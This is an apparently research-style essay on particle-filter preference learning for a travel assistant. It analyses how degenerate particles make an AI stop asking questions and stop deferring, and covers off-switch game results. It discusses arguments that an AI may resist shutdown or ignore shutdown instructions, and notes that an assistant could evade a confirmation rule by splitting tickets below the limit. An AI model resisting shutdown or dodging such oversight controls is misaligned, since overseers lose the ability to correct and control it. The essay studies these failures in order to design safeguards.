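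The reply also fails when an assistant uses its uncertainty, for instance to choose questions or to decide whether to check with the traveller before booking. The probabilities then have to be right too, so agreement on the best journey is not enough.

### What published coverage tests have found

A coverage test measures how often a method's intervals contain the true value. If its 90% intervals contain that value only 60% of the time, the method is overconfident. Most of the available evidence on particle estimates of fixed parameters comes from fields other than preference learning.

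*A multivariate evolutionary generalised linear model framework with adaptive estimation* (2020) reports overly narrow intervals in a model of insurance claims. The true values of many parameters were close to the estimates but outside their intervals. The paper attributes this mainly to particle degeneracy.

Kantas and colleagues compared a particle method that includes MCMC moves with a nearly exact posterior computed on a fine grid. They ran the method 100 times with 5,000 particles on the same 50,000 simulated observations. As data accumulated, the average reported variance fell increasingly below the true posterior variance. After about 15,000 observations, estimates from different runs began to disagree sharply. Kantas and colleagues warn that plots of the estimates can give a "false sense of security". Their model included a moving hidden state, and the moves relied on summaries of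 each particle's past states, which also degenerate. The travel assistant can compute its likelihood exactly from the stored answers, so it should do better. But the beam filters that Kamariotis and colleagues tested had no hidden state either, and their posteriors were still too narrow when they used too few moves.

Combining independent runs may help. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021) tests posterior approximations learned from simulations and finds that credible regions from ensembles of neural networks contain the true parameters more often than those from single networks. Averaging the two seeds above would give a 50% probability that the traveller pays €60 to save two hours. This is still a rough correction, but it is closer to the exact figure of about 70% than either seed's answer.

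The closest test using pairwise comparisons is in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). It simulated raters who chose at random between two equally good items, with 50 comparisons per rater and 10,000 trials. Two of the methods wrongly found a difference in close to the expected 1% of trials. The test examined item scores rather than a person's reward parameter.

None of these studies measures the coverage of a particle posterior over human preferences, and possibly no published study does. A designer could easily test coverage in simulation by drawing 1,000 travellers from the prior, having each answer sixty questions, and checking whether the 90% intervals for the price coefficient contain the true value for about 900 of them. Real travellers' coefficients cannot be observed, so a test with people would have to compare the assistant's predictions with answers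 it had not yet seen.

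## Effects on the questions an agent asks and on when it defers

The spread of the particles matters when the assistant chooses its own questions, decides when to stop asking, or decides whether to book without checking with the traveller. If most of the original particle values are gone, the assistant tends to underestimate how useful it is to ask the traveller.

### Information gain from a finite list

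The information gain of a question is the entropy of the answer the assistant predicts, minus the average entropy the answer would have if the assistant knew θ. For a question with two options, let p_i be the probability that particle i gives to the first option. Then

gain ≈ h(Σ_i W_i · p_i) − Σ_i W_i · h(p_i), where h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This rearranges the sum used earlier for the choice between journeys A and B. The five equally weighted particles give A an average probability of 0.45, so the first term is 0.99 bits. The second term is 0.67 bits, and the difference is 0.32 bits.

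Bıyık and colleagues interpret the first term as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second as the person's own uncertainty when answering. Subtracting the second term makes the robot less likely to ask questions whose options anyone would find hard to choose between. An older rule, volume removal, lacks this correction, and they prove that a choice between identical options gets the highest possible score under it. In their user study, 15 people working with simulations and 12 with a real robot found the information-gain questions easier to answer.

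The gain also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the weights. Entropy cannot be negative, so no question can score more than the current entropy of the weights after the assistant merges copies of the same value. With K distinct values, this entropy is at most log₂ K bits. With one value, the two terms of the formula are equal and every question scores zero.

A two-option question yields at most one bit, so the log₂ K limit restricts a single such question only when the particles hold just one distinct value (K = 1). The limit also applies to the total information the agent can expect from all future questions. With twelve distinct values, that total is at most about 3.6 bits, and that maximum is lower when the weights are uneven.

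Statisticians who design experiments face the same limit. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) shows that a common estimate of information gain cannot exceed log(L + 1), where L is the number of extra parameter samples used for comparison. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) advises caution with such estimates when the true information gain is high or the samples are few.

### Stopping too early

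Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and prove that a robot should stop asking when every question's information gain is below its penalty. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a series of questions yields at most the sum of what each would yield if asked now. If no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions is either. The proof holds for any belief, including a wrong one, so a robot with a collapsed particle set stops when its collapsed belief makes stopping optimal, even though the answers it has received don't justify that belief.

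The two versions of the travel assistant received the same 120 answers but started from different random seeds. The weights in the first version have an entropy of 0.04 bits, so it cannot expect any question to yield more than that. If a question must be expected to yield at least 0.05 bits to be worth asking, this version stops asking. Yet under the exact posterior, a choice in which one journey is €200 cheaper but six hours longer would yield about 0.06 bits. The estimate for this question is 0.003 bits in the first version and 0.02 in the second.

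An agent with a collapsed particle set doesn't always stop asking questions too soon. If two very different parameter values remain with equal weights, a search through thousands of candidate questions will probably find one that separates them and score it highly, even if the exact posterior has already ruled both out.

Tests of the stopping rule do not show how it behaves with degenerate particles. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık and colleagues ran the rule with 100 simulated users and reported results from four simulated environments, including driving and reaching with a robot arm. The rule stopped close to the point that maximised total gain minus total cost. However, the gain was itself estimated from samples, so the tests could have missed a consistently low estimate. They also drew their samples with Metropolis–Hastings, which avoids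 the gradual loss of values in a reweighted set.

### Questions that only separate the survivors

A question scores well if the particles predict different answers to it. In the two earlier readings, the traveller is either in a hurry (coefficients of −0.5 for duration and −0.1 for changes) or dislikes changing (−0.1 and −0.9). Suppose the price coefficient is equally likely to be −0.8 or −1.2 under either reading. The table gives the information gain of two questions, in bits, before and after resampling deletes the second reading.

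| Question | Both readings present | Only the hurried reading left |
|---|---|---|
| One journey is €200 cheaper and otherwise the same | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One journey is an hour shorter but has an extra change | 0.06 | 0 |

The assistant would ask about the change if it still had both readings, but without the second it asks about price and will never choose the question that could expose the mistake. The traveller may still contradict it by chance when making an ordinary booking. QUIVER would likewise not look for evidence of any values it lost.

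The particles can also determine which questions the assistant considers. Tung and colleagues sample reward parameters from the current belief, keep a diverse subset, work out the best route for each and then score pairs of these routes. If every sample had the same coefficient for changes, the program would not design any pair to test that coefficient. If all the samples were identical, there would be only one route and nothing to compare. Their program redraws its samples by MCMC, so it is less prone to this problem than a program that keeps its original samples.

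In the October 2026 study *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot learns from human demonstrations and then uses a finite posterior sample to choose questions about features the demonstrator neglected. The program draws this sample with Metropolis–Hastings from the posterior given the demonstrations, and in the user study it drew a new sample after every answer. Because no weights carry over from one question to the next, the study is not an example of weight degeneracy, and it reports none.

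Misplaced confidence can be hard to correct with questions. In a kitchen test, a standard method started from demonstrations that neglected either a cat or a stove. After ten questions chosen by information gain, the robot still carried a knife too close to whichever one the demonstrations had neglected. Misleading data caused this error, not lost samples, but a particle set that is wrongly certain about a feature gives the assistant just as little reason to ask about it.

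Choosing questions by information gain also makes the particle weights degenerate fastest. Kleinegesse, Drovandi and Gutmann (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models via Mutual Information*, point out that the gain equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size result then implies that each bit the assistant learns roughly doubles the number of prior draws it needs.

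### The off-switch game

The assistant faces a similar decision when it has a booking in mind and could go ahead or check first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this decision in a simple model. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and let the human approve it or switch the robot off.

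A rational human approves exactly when U is at least zero, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the robot can get the larger of E[U] and zero. Its gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals

σ · φ(μ/σ) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. With a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, waiting is worth 0.57 and acting at once is worth 0.30, so the robot gains 0.27 by deferring. With a single particle at 0.3, both are worth 0.30 and the gain is zero.

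Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot's gain from deferring to a rational human is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. A robot can therefore lose all incentive to defer while its particles still have many distinct values, if U has the same sign under all of them.

A small sample of good posterior draws does less harm. In the bell-curve example, the average estimate of the gain is 0.11 with two independent draws, 0.20 with five and 0.24 with ten. This average never exceeds the true gain, because sampling error in the mean can only raise the average value of max(E[U], 0). Small samples therefore bias the robot towards acting alone.

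The two versions of the travel assistant show the more serious case. Each must decide whether to pay €60 to save the traveller two hours. Under the exact posterior, asking the traveller first gains about 0.04 units of reward, worth about €3 to this traveller. The first version estimates the gain at 0.001 units and the second at 0.007, or 14 cents and 50 cents by their own estimates of the price coefficient. If an interruption costs the traveller the equivalent of €1, both versions should ask, but neither does, and one buys the faster journey while the other turns it down.

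### When the person can be wrong

With a rational human, a robot that has one particle is merely indifferent about deferring. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the same robot strictly prefers not to defer. Suppose the human approves an action with probability π(U) = σ(U), the Bradley–Terry probability with β = 1, where σ( ) is the logistic function. For a bell-shaped belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from deferring is

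σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

where π′ is the slope of π. The first term rewards deferring to someone whose approval depends on U, and the second is the loss if the overruling had nothing to do with U. The table keeps the mean at 0.3 and changes only the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Gain with a rational human | Gain with a noisy human |
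|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| 0 (one particle) | 0 | −0.13 |

If the standard deviation should be 1 but the particles have collapsed, the robot fails to consult a person it should consult. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a robot that estimates a person's utilities from stated preferences. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off-switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those utilities. The table also shows that uncertainty is not sufficient, since deferring is unattractive with this much noise even when a standard deviation of 0.5 is justified.

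Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a little noise in a user's answers may be enough to make asking worse than acting. In the example, an assistant believes a hotel's value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking a perfectly reliable user first is worth 40.5. If the user answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

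The off-switch result also assumes that the robot aims to maximise the human's utility, that asking does not lower that utility, and that the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. Neth adds that the robot must be certain it will update by Bayes' rule, and argues that real systems can only approximate this. An agent that knows its updates may be wrong can sometimes rationally refuse free information. If a particle filter has collapsed undetected, the failure is simpler, because the agent calculates that it has nothing left to learn.

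### Should deference rest on uncertainty?

Some researchers argue that uncertainty about human values is a poor basis for making an AI defer to people, even when the AI computes that uncertainty exactly. *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that defers because people know more about its goal than it does. The AI may prefer to learn what they know by watching them, after which it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown from the start. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

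*Fully updated deference is not a strong argument*, a post defending that programme, replies that the fault lies in the example's prior, which gives zero probability to what people actually want. If the true values are among the AI's candidates and its beliefs are sound, the post argues, its refusal may serve people's interests. Paul Christiano comments on the post that finding such a prior is the hard part, and that many researchers want deference precisely as protection against getting the prior wrong.

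The reply is reasonable for an assistant that does exact Bayesian inference, but weaker for one that uses particles. Even if the prior covers the true θ, the particles may not, and the assistant then behaves as if it had fully updated long before it has enough evidence to justify doing so.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a similar point about programming errors and lists approximate inference among the likely sources of trouble. In one of his examples, an agent has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. The faulty agent ignores shutdown instructions, and the possible loss is so large that no human strategy has a positive expected reward. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can achieve an expected reward of 0.9.

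### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to refresh the particles before any consequential decision, such as buying a non-refundable ticket or ending the questions. With 600 recorded answers, ten proposals for each of 2,000 particles require 12 million likelihood evaluations, which probably take about a second. The assistant should refresh the particles regardless of its effective sample size. If the prior has separate clusters, the assistant should also start new MCMC chains in each one.

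Researchers have tested refreshing particles when choosing questions, but not as a way to preserve deference. *Nesting Particle Filters for Experimental Design in Dynamical Systems* (2024) resamples and moves its parameter particles whenever the effective sample size falls below 75% of the total. *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (2019) also uses the acceptance rate from a trial step to set the number of MCMC steps, so that each particle has a chosen probability of moving at least once. At the 28% acceptance rate calculated earlier for six features, a particle needs 15 steps to have a 99% chance of moving.

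If the assistant asks a fixed number of questions, a collapsed particle set can't end the conversation early. Tung and colleagues use a fixed number, and the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* used ten questions per task. These studies show that fixing the number is practical, but they didn't compare it with stopping when gain is low under degeneracy. A fixed number also doesn't show whether the assistant has learned enough.

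An outside check could provide that. *Central limit theorem for sequential Monte Carlo methods* recommends running about ten independent filters in parallel to monitor degeneracy. The assistant could then keep asking questions until all the filters agree. Pooling the two seeds' beliefs equally, for example, gives a score of 0.31 bits for the question about the €200 saving and a gain of 0.17 from asking about the €60 offer. Both figures are well above the exact ones, so the pooled assistant asks more questions than it needs to, which is safer than asking too few. This use of parallel filters is a suggestion based on calculation, and none of the studies above tested it.

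Checking predictions against the person's choices also has limits. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which an agent follows instructions for a trial period, then keeps deferring unless its model predicted them accurately. This would probably catch a particle set that predicts badly. But if every extra change on a route added two hours during the trial, an assistant that had lost the hypothesis that the traveller dislikes changing would still pass, because travel time alone would predict the same choices.

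A floor on uncertainty may do little to encourage deference. Suppose the assistant has one particle at U = 0.3 and reserves 5% of its belief for the correct normal distribution, with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1. With a rational traveller, the gain from deferring rises from zero to 0.013, a twentieth of what it would be under the correct distribution alone. With the noisy traveller in the table, the reserve would have to reach 64% before deferring became worthwhile. A floor is more useful for choosing questions, because it keeps the assistant considering possibilities it would otherwise neglect.

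The closest experimental evidence for such a floor comes from *Asking Smarter Questions*, whose method discards what the demonstrations implied about neglected features and gives those features a flat prior. In simulation, this improved the learned reward over the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. When the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started from a worse position. In their model calculations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that inflating uncertainty beyond the correct posterior made a robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

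A designer can also require confirmation for certain bookings, such as non-refundable tickets above a limit set by the traveller, regardless of what the particles imply. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also studies when to apply human oversight without relying on uncertainty about preferences. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module, but the support for it comes from worked examples, and in some of them the agent avoids the situations where the module would act. A travel assistant could similarly avoid the confirmation rule by splitting an expensive trip into tickets that each fall below the limit, so the payment system should apply the rule to the total price of the trip.
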